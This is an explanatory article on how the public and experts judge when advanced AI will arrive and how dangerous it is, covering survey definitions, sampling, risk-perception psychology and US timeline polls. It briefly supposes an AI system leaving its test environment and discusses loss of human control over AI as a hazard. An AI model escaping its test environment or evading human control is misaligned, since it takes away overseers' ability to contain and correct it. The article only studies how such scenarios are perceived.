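# How the public judges when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is, and where experts differ

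## What is being compared: beliefs, experts and ways of measuring them

Public perception of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means what people outside the field believe about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and with what consequences. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists have surveyed these beliefs since at least 2014, mostly in the United States and Britain. More recently, forecasting researchers have begun to put the same questions to AI researchers, economists and people with a strong record of prediction. Answers differ both between these groups and within them. Some of the differences are real disagreements about the future, but others arise because studies use one word for several ideas, count different people as experts, and record beliefs in forms that can't be converted into one another.

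### Timing, risk and overall value

A person who tells a pollster they are worried about very advanced AI could be expressing any of three beliefs. The first is about timing, meaning when, if ever, AI will reach a stated level of capability. A person's estimate of that date is their AI timeline. The second is about risk, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The third is about overall value, meaning whether AI will leave people better or worse off on balance.

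A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. A software engineer may expect human-level AI by 2030 and look forward to it, while a retired teacher who thinks such a machine impossible may still fear what present-day AI does to elections. Specialists also distinguish between these beliefs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. A single question about whether they were optimistic or pessimistic would have hidden this. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), panellists gave separate answers on when human-level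 AI will arrive and how AI will affect the United States overall, which is a clearer design than a single combined question.

### Four terms, and what a definition does to a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human intellectual work at least as well as people. An example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software, each as well as a competent professional.

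Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An example would be a system that outclassed the best humans in biology, engineering, law and persuasion as thoroughly as chess programs outclass grandmasters. A chess program is not superintelligent because it is superhuman in only one field. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, so two respondents may picture very different machines when asked about AGI.

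Transformative AI is AI that changes work and the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If AI raised an economy's growth from 2% to 20% a year, most people who use the term would call that AI transformative, even if no single system could match people at everything.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. If people could never again overrule AI systems, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

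AGI is the most problematic of the four. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

Researchers who ask respondents for a date have to define advanced AI more exactly, and their definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. An early one comes from a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and another from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

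| Name of the milestone | Where it comes from | What machines must be able to do | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Müller and Bostrom, quoted by Sarma and colleagues | Most human professions | A typical human |
| Human-level machine intelligence | *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid for the task in 2019 |
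| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided and more cheaply | Human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, unaided and more cheaply | Human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 |

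A machine that could do any office job but could not rewire a house would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not the "every task" test, if that test is read literally. If the machine cost six times as much as an employee, it would meet neither.

Even definitions that seem to describe the same event can produce very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about "every task" and others about "every occupation". The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend as a belief about the world. The occupation group had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and, unlike the task group, had not been told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may also have imagined firms actually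 replacing their staff, although the text told them to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. A change in answers caused by how a question is asked, rather than by what people believe, is called a wording effect.

The word "arrive" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into ordinary products, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users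 within two months, so electricity is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take.

### Who counts as an expert

In these studies, experts are people the researchers count as knowing AI professionally, and they have quite different knowledge. AI researchers know the technology. Company staff and leaders may have seen systems that the public has not, but their firms gain or lose depending on what people expect. Economists study how inventions spread through firms and labour markets, and policy researchers work on laws and institutions.

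How experts are selected matters as much as their profession. Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey used a looser criterion. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents came from the 100 most-cited AI authors, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. People who attend such a conference have chosen to work on general intelligence, so their views of its prospects are unlikely to be typical of the field.

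Mixed panels raise the same issue. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The largest group behind any "median expert" figure is therefore people who mostly do not build AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) instead separates 69 economists from 52 AI industry and policy experts, and also includes 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

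Those accurate forecasters are usually superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The name comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s. After the first year, the organisers put the top 2% of forecasters in teams of their own, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports that these forecasters' scores stayed high two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If the high scores had come from luck, they should have fallen back after the first year.

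This is why superforecasters belong in a separate group. Unlike AI researchers, they have a forecasting record but no special knowledge of AI. Neither qualification clearly leads to better forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review, traces the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% to a comparison in which part of the advantage came from the method of combining forecasts. In the best study the reviewers found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

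### How surveys record a belief

The simplest format is a statement that people agree or disagree with. It is easy to report, but a single statement often contains several ideas. Someone who agrees that "AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it" may care about only half of the sentence. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends combining several items into one score, because the errors in individual items then partly cancel out. By its count, 65% of questions in the field are still not combined this way.

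Scales from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" measure perceived risk, meaning how dangerous a person judges something to be. Grace and colleagues used such a scale and say they cannot tell whether a scenario scored high because people thought it likely, disastrous, or both. Concern may also reflect a lack of social trust, which is the willingness to rely on the people or institutions that manage a hazard. For example, a passenger who distrusts the airline worries more about the same aeroplane.

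Probabilities look more exact, and they let researchers separate likelihood from severity and, in time, check who was right. But many people have no stable number in mind for a rare event. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question. Estimates fell steeply when the graduates saw example odds for other unlikely events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the tournament behind that study. In the discussion of it, one contributor expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, and another replied that nobody knew how much weaker.

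The wording of a question affects experts' answers too. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question, a method known as a survey experiment. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing policy on such estimates. They can still be used to compare groups, because a difference between two groups' answers to the same question carries some information even when neither number is credible.

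Forecast dates can depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can fix the years and ask for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?") or fix the probabilities and ask for years ("by when is it 50% likely?"). In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people given fixed years put the 50% point for the "every task" milestone 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

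A group's forecast also depends on how its answers are combined. A median forecast is the middle answer in the group. If three people say 2030, 2035 and 2090, the median is 2035 and the average is about 2052. Most studies use the median because a single extreme answer has little effect on it. Grace and colleagues calculated their date of 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average curve reached 50%. Commentators often call that date a median, but it is not the middle answer in the group.

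Some forecast dates also assume that AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it is that most of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then asked in what year this would happen if it does. A forecaster who answers 80% and gives 2050 as the even-odds year is putting the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

Headlines can misdescribe what a survey measured, as happened with the same panel. In 2025 panellists estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average shares as the probabilities of those scenarios. These are different quantities, because a forecaster who is certain of moderate progress may still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute revised the text,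 as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

### Who answers, and answers made up on the spot

In survey research on AI, the general public means adults sampled without regard to their expertise in AI. In a random (or probability) sample, the pollster selects the participants, and every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. In a quota sample, the pollster recruits volunteers until their numbers match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, or weights the answers afterwards to achieve that match. A self-selected sample consists of people who chose to take part. Of the 112 public-opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used random samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments.

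Quotas make a sample match the population only on the traits the pollster chose. Nine in ten AI opinion studies run online, and people who seldom go online presumably know the least about AI, whatever their age. The public members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are mostly especially engaged participants from earlier research. They are weighted to resemble the US population, but weighting cannot correct for their greater interest in forecasting. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to post one, is even further from a random sample. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

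Random sampling makes it possible to calculate the margin of error, the range around a result within which the true figure probably lies. For a share near one half, at the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. A sample of 1,000 gives about 3 percentage points either way. The same formula gives 5 points for 401 people and almost 14 for 52, so a ten-point gap between groups of those sizes could easily be chance. The formula covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling, not the error from a biased sample, so a margin of error reported for a self-selected poll means little.

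Dreksler and colleagues found far more data on the United States and Britain than on the Global South. As of January 2025, they knew of no survey that had tracked American attitudes to AI over time, whereas researchers in Germany had surveyed about 1,000 people every month from 2020 to 2024.

Some respondents have no view until an interviewer asks for one. One theory in political science holds that people answer by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds at the time. An earlier question about crime can therefore affect answers to a later one about safety, and a film seen last week might affect answers about AI. Some people also claim knowledge they cannot have. When the polling company Ipsos included an invented politician in a 2022 poll, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about the candidate. About 4% of respondents reliably say that lizard people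 control the world, and the Pew Research Center has found that 4 to 7% of respondents in self-selected online polls give bogus answers that lean towards approval. If 5% of people in a poll express a startling belief about AI, the result may therefore not show that anyone holds it.

Only 11% of the questions that Dreksler and colleagues examined offered a "don't know" option for people without an opinion. This matters most for questions about AGI or extinction, ideas that many respondents are encountering for the first time. Prompted answers also don't measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has raised it, for example when they vote. To measure salience, pollsters have to leave AI out of the question, for instance by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country and counting how many mention AI.

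## What risk-perception theory says about unfamiliar dangers

In the 1970s, when many citizens feared nuclear power far more than the engineers who worked on it did, psychologists began to study how ordinary people judge technological dangers. They developed their theories by studying hazards such as cars, pesticides and handguns, which had already killed people and for which statistics existed. Advanced AI has no comparable record, so applying the theories to it goes beyond the evidence for them. Most of the theories concern perceived risk. Some are also relevant to whether people expect AI to do more good than harm, but only one, about how people misjudge growth, is relevant to when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

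### Dread and the unknown

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its size. On that measure, a hazard that kills one person every day is as bad as one that kills 3,650 people in a single accident every ten years. Most people see a difference between the two. In the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many numerical scales to find out what else they take into account.

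*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a model for later research, surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands, a group far from a random sample of Americans. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 self-selected Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

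Some participants rated the risk of dying from each of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power, and others rated each one's benefit to society. Both groups ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as the lowest got 20. Everyone then judged whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or could safely be riskier, and by what factor its risk should fall or could rise.

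In the last step, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or years later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and how new it is. The other four covered whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people have learned to live with it or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

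Averaging the answers gives a table with 30 rows and nine columns, and many of the columns rise and fall together. In 2013, ratings of how well a risk was known to science and how well it was known to the people exposed had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Hazards that people dreaded also tended to be those they thought likely to kill. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces overlapping columns like these with a few underlying dimensions. It finds the combination of columns that captures the most variation between hazards, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and then rotates these dimensions until each column belongs mainly to one of them.

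Fischhoff and colleagues found two dimensions of perceived risk. The first, dread risk, covers hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits to the dread dimension. In *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), Paul Slovic mapped 81 hazards on these two dimensions and reported that dread mattered most to lay people, who wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

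*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compares people's ratings of risk with technical estimates of yearly deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 items. Lay people's ratings correlated only moderately with these estimates. The ratings by members of the League of Women Voters could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. Since those guesses are beliefs about deaths, the result does not mean that people ignore mortality. They seem to care about how many people a hazard could kill as well as how many it usually does.

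Nuclear power is the clearest case. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. According to *Rating the Risks*, this fear of disaster explained much or all of the difference between nuclear power's high perceived risk and its low death toll.

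Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the Oregon group had 35 years earlier (a correlation of 0.83). The same two dimensions appeared again, with dread now the stronger influence. In 1978, the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, but in 2013 that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average found their current level of risk about acceptable. The sample was small, and many of the 30 risks had fallen since the 1970s, but the result suggests that people who find AI dangerous will not necessarily want it restricted.

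### Three AI dangers on the two axes

The table below shows roughly how the scheme would apply to AI. The dread score is the average of four of the nine ratings, and the unknown score is the average of another four, with some scales reversed so that 7 always means more dread or less knowledge. A full factor analysis would weight the scales, but simple averages are close enough for an illustration. The rows for nuclear power, motor vehicles and food colouring use Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 data. The ratings in the three AI rows are made up, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

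| Hazard | Uncontrollable, catastrophic, dreaded, fatal | Dread score | Delayed, unknown to those exposed, unknown to science, new | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (measured) | 5.8, 6.0, 5.3, 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.4, 3.6, 2.5, 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Motor vehicles (measured) | 3.6, 4.1, 2.6, 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Food colouring (measured) | 3.8, 2.6, 2.1, 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.7, 5.0, 3.2, 3.9 | 4.5 |
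| AI misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computers (illustrative) | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 2, 5, 4, 6 | 4.3 |
| Job loss across an occupation (illustrative) | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 3.3 | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 |
| Loss of human control over AI systems (illustrative) | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.5 | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 |

On these numbers, loss of control scores higher than nuclear power on both axes. If people judge AI as they judge other hazards, those who take loss of control seriously should find it extremely frightening, although it has never killed anyone. Misuse comes close to nuclear power on dread. Job loss scores below motor vehicles, mainly because the original scales are about death. Losing a career can ruin a person without being fatal, so the low score is a poor measure of how much people worry about their jobs.

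The scales also measure what people think a danger is like, but not whether they believe it is real. Someone who regards loss of control of AI as science fiction might describe it as catastrophic, uncontrollable and new, and still not worry about it. A scenario's position on the two axes is therefore a better guide to how much it frightens people who believe it could happen than to how many people believe that. Philipp Brauner and colleagues have since asked members of the public and AI experts to rate AI scenarios on scales in this tradition.

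### Feelings and vivid examples

In the real world, risky technologies tend to have large benefits, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. But the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they often think it is. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to whether people liked the activity in general. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). On this view, people use their overall feeling that a technology is good or bad (affect) as a mental shortcut (a heuristic) for judging both its risks and its benefits.

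Finucane and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 hazards, some with a limit of about five seconds per answer. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, the limit should strengthen the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. The average correlation between the two did strengthen, from −0.12 to −0.37. In the other experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about three technologies. A text saying that nuclear power was safe, with nothing about its usefulness, lowered its average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10 and raised its benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0.

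When a text changed the rating it was about, whether risk or benefit, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 self-selected American and British participants and again found the inverse relationship, except that reading about low benefits did not make people think a technology riskier. Efendic and colleagues also note that the design cannot prove that feeling causes the effect. A reader could, for instance, reason that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and therefore delivers what it promises.

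The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit may also depend on the same person judging both. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, separate groups rated risk and benefit, and the two were unrelated across the 30 hazards. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 online participants rated both, and the inverse relationship was very strong.

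If the affect heuristic applies to AI, the public's beliefs about its risk and its overall value should move together, although these are separate questions. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may conclude that AI is less likely to escape human control, even though enjoying a chatbot is little reason to think so. A news story about an AI-designed medicine should reduce fear of AI weapons. But if the British and American result carries over to AI, a story saying that AI is overhyped would not necessarily make people more afraid of it.

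Vivid examples also influence how people judge risk. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that availability affected their own results. Their participants rated small aircraft, handguns, mountain climbing and skiing as much more likely to kill many people at once than the 1978 group did. Shortly before the study, an airliner had crashed in San Francisco, a gunman had killed several people in Florida, and avalanches had killed skiers. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it is plausible but untested.

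Availability could raise or lower the perceived risk of AI. Films about murderous machines make an uprising easy to imagine, which should make it seem more likely. But nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people who rely on real examples may judge the risk to be small. Slow harms, such as a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines, have neither films nor memories to bring them to mind, so availability would lead people to underestimate them.

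### News, groups and values

People learn about most dangers from others. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compare society to a stereo receiver that turns some signals up and others down. Scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and friends each receive information about a danger, drop part of it, add their own interpretation and pass it on. Reactions tend to grow when the information is plentiful, dramatic or disputed by experts, and when it brings up powerful images, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy.

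Those reactions have consequences of their own. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania will probably never kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules and reduced the use of reactors around the world. The effects can also reach competitors who did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers celebrated until worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by over 25%.

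Public alarm depends less on the number of victims than on what an event seems to reveal about the future. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A minor accident in a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. By the same reasoning, an AI system that left its test environment and did no damage could alarm people more than a fatal accident with a familiar machine. Open disagreement among AI researchers should also increase concern, even though some of them are reassuring.

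The same process can also make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented hazards that get relatively little public attention. Everyday use of helpful AI tools could similarly make AI seem less dangerous. The framework's weakness is that it allows for both strong and weak reactions, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it could ever predict which would follow. They also reject the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts, which makes it hard to say what the public is amplifying, other than technical experts' estimates.

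When a risk is complex, lay people may also rely on the authorities that manage it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) name AI as an example of such a risk in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*.

Groups also differ in what they consider dangerous. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people fear what threatens their preferred way of organising society. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed this into a theory of cultural cognition. His surveys place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. People who are hierarchical and individualist tend to value commerce and dislike interference with it, so they are inclined to doubt claims that an industry is dangerous. People who are egalitarian and communitarian tend to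 distrust large firms and readily believe such claims.

Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). Most of their American participants knew little about it, and the cultural groups held similar views when given no further information. The groups disagreed more among participants who first read a balanced summary of possible risks and benefits, with hierarchical individualists giving more weight to the benefits and egalitarian communitarians to the risks. In a later study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan found that the groups' disagreement about climate change was greatest among people who scored highest in science and mathematics.

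If AI followed the same course, informing people about it would divide them instead of bringing them closer to the experts. The theory is less clear about which side would worry, since egalitarians might fear the power of technology companies and hierarchical people might fear the loss of established authority to machines. Many technologies also never become a matter of group identity, at least in the United States, where Kahan did most of this work. Cultural cognition therefore describes a way AI could become divisive, but whether it does depends largely on politicians and the media.

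### "It will happen to other people"

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American college students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates' chances. On average they thought themselves more likely than others to have good experiences and less likely to have bad ones. This tendency was stronger for misfortunes that people believe they can control, and for those whose typical victim is unlike them.

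Losing a job to AI fits both conditions. An accountant may believe that hard work will protect her, and picture the victims as call-centre staff. Fraud using AI-generated voices is similar, since many people think only the gullible fall for it. People are therefore likely to expect AI to harm society, or workers in general, more than themselves. This kind of optimism cannot apply to human extinction, because everybody would die.

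Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that much of the evidence for optimism bias could be a statistical artefact. If 10 of an office's 100 workers each have a 50% chance of losing their jobs to AI and the other 90 each have a 5% chance, the average chance is 9.5%, so 90 workers are right to say their risk is below average. A poll in which most people consider themselves safer than average is therefore weak evidence of self-deception. Researchers would need to know each person's actual risk to be sure.

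### Misjudging growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), had people continue series of numbers that grew by a roughly constant factor, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Five steps later that series passes 20,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

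Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. The system could do 64-hour tasks after three years and 1,024-hour tasks, about half a working year, after five. Someone who saw the length rise from one hour to two in the first six months, and expected it to keep rising by an hour every six months, would predict seven hours after three years and 11 after five. They would also expect the system to take about 500 years to reach 1,000-hour tasks, when it would take about five.

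If AI progress is exponential and stays that way, this bias should lead people to expect advanced AI too late. But growth can slow when money, electricity or data run short, and then a late forecast may turn out to be right even if it came from the bias. Many people have probably never seen a graph of AI progress, so they would be guessing rather than misjudging a trend. Specialists may have the same bias, since explanation and experience did little to help Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants.

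### How much dread and novelty explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the psychometric approach, argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that dread and novelty explain only about 20% of the differences between individuals' risk ratings, and cultural theory only 5 to 10%. Published psychometric studies reported much stronger correlations because, he said, they analysed averages. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so the remaining pattern looks much stronger than it is in any one person.

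Suppose dread accounts for 20% of the variation in individual ratings, and personal quirks that are independent of one another account for the other 80%. Averaging over 75 people cuts the variation from quirks from 80 units to about 1.07, while the 20 units from dread remain. Dread then accounts for 20 ÷ 21.07, or about 95%, of the variation in the averages, although no individual's judgement has become more predictable.

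Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey's study supports Sjöberg on this point. They added current concerns such as global warming and fake news to the list of hazards and found the two dimensions in the averages, but only modest support for them in individual answers. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that averages are the right thing to study when the question is why a society worries more about nuclear power than about cars. The theory may also help explain why loss of control over AI frightens people more than an ordinary software fault does. But it is poor at explaining why one person worries about AI and their neighbour does not, and many polls are about such differences.

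Sjöberg also doubted that dread explains anything. Saying that you dread a hazard is almost the same as saying that it is risky, so one answer naturally predicts the other. Finucane and colleagues partly met this objection with experiments that changed one judgement and observed the other, although they changed what people read and did not manipulate their feelings directly. Sjöberg proposed that a missing factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, explained more than novelty did. People who morally object to building thinking machines might rate AI as risky for this reason, however familiar it becomes.

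In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright questioned another central claim of the theory, that experts and the public judge risk differently. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, and many writers concluded that experts calculate while the public reacts emotionally. Rowe and Wright examined the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The original study had only 15 experts, from varied professions, who could hardly have had special knowledge of all 30 hazards. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in traits such as sex, age and education, which are linked to perceived risk regardless of what a person knows.

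Specialists often rate the dangers of their own field much lower than outsiders do. Sjöberg reported in 2002 that nuclear-waste experts saw far less risk than the public, but that both groups based their ratings on similar considerations. Experts may see less risk because they know more, or because people who fear a technology seldom choose to work on it.

The old contrast between calculating experts and fearful citizens is even harder to defend for AI. The experts of 1979 could follow death statistics because they existed for most of the hazards. No such statistics exist for human extinction or loss of control, so AI researchers, like the public, must rely on judgement to estimate these risks. Their estimates can change with the wording of the question, as they did in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

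## Polls on when advanced AI will arrive

In some American polls the typical respondent has expected AGI within a few years, although people who underestimate exponential growth should expect advanced AI to arrive late. In Sweden, by contrast, 72% of respondents said that machines would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. Americans and Swedes may differ, but pollsters also ask about dates in such different ways that the same person could seem to expect advanced AI soon in one poll and doubt it in another.

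### American forecasts in 2018 and 2023

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, using weights from the polling company YouGov to make the sample match the population. They describe the answers in *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one. The tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions, as travel agents do, but not work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

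Respondents then gave the probability that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe averaged the respondents' probability curves, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2026. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a lower median of 73% for 2068.

The median of 54% is less exact than it looks. Most of the quartiles that GovAI reports are 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% or 97 to 98%, so respondents were probably choosing between bands of probability. 54% doesn't fit this pattern, but it is the group's average. The result includes all 2,000 respondents, although 18% answered "I don't know" when asked whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. Zhang and Dafoe may therefore have assigned the average to people who gave no probability. If so, the median is 54% partly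 because many Americans gave no estimate.

A 2017 pilot used a different definition and got similar answers. It asked self-selected workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk when computers would have the intelligence of an average human being. Their median probabilities were 44% within ten years, 62% within 20 and 83% within 50. Matching an average person is arguably easier than beating the median person at almost every task, so these probabilities should have been higher, but they were slightly lower. The samples differed, but respondents in both cases may have been forecasting "very clever machines" without paying much attention to the definition.

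After ChatGPT had made advanced AI a common topic, a survey that asked for a number of years produced very short timelines. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, conducted between May and July 2023 with a quota sample of 1,099 American adults from commercial panels. The questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and respondents could enter a number, say that the event had already happened, or say that it never would. The median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

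By most definitions AGI is at least human-level, so it should not arrive three years before human-level AI. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, did not define the terms because it wanted to record what people already understood by them. Some respondents may have taken "general" to mean "versatile", which ChatGPT already was. Keen forecasters can also be inconsistent. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasts on separate questions implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI, because each question had its own definition.

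The AIMS medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", which makes the medians earlier. If 40 of 100 people expect AGI within five years, 30 expect it in 20 years and 30 say never, the median among those who gave a date is within five years, but the median of the whole group is 20 years.

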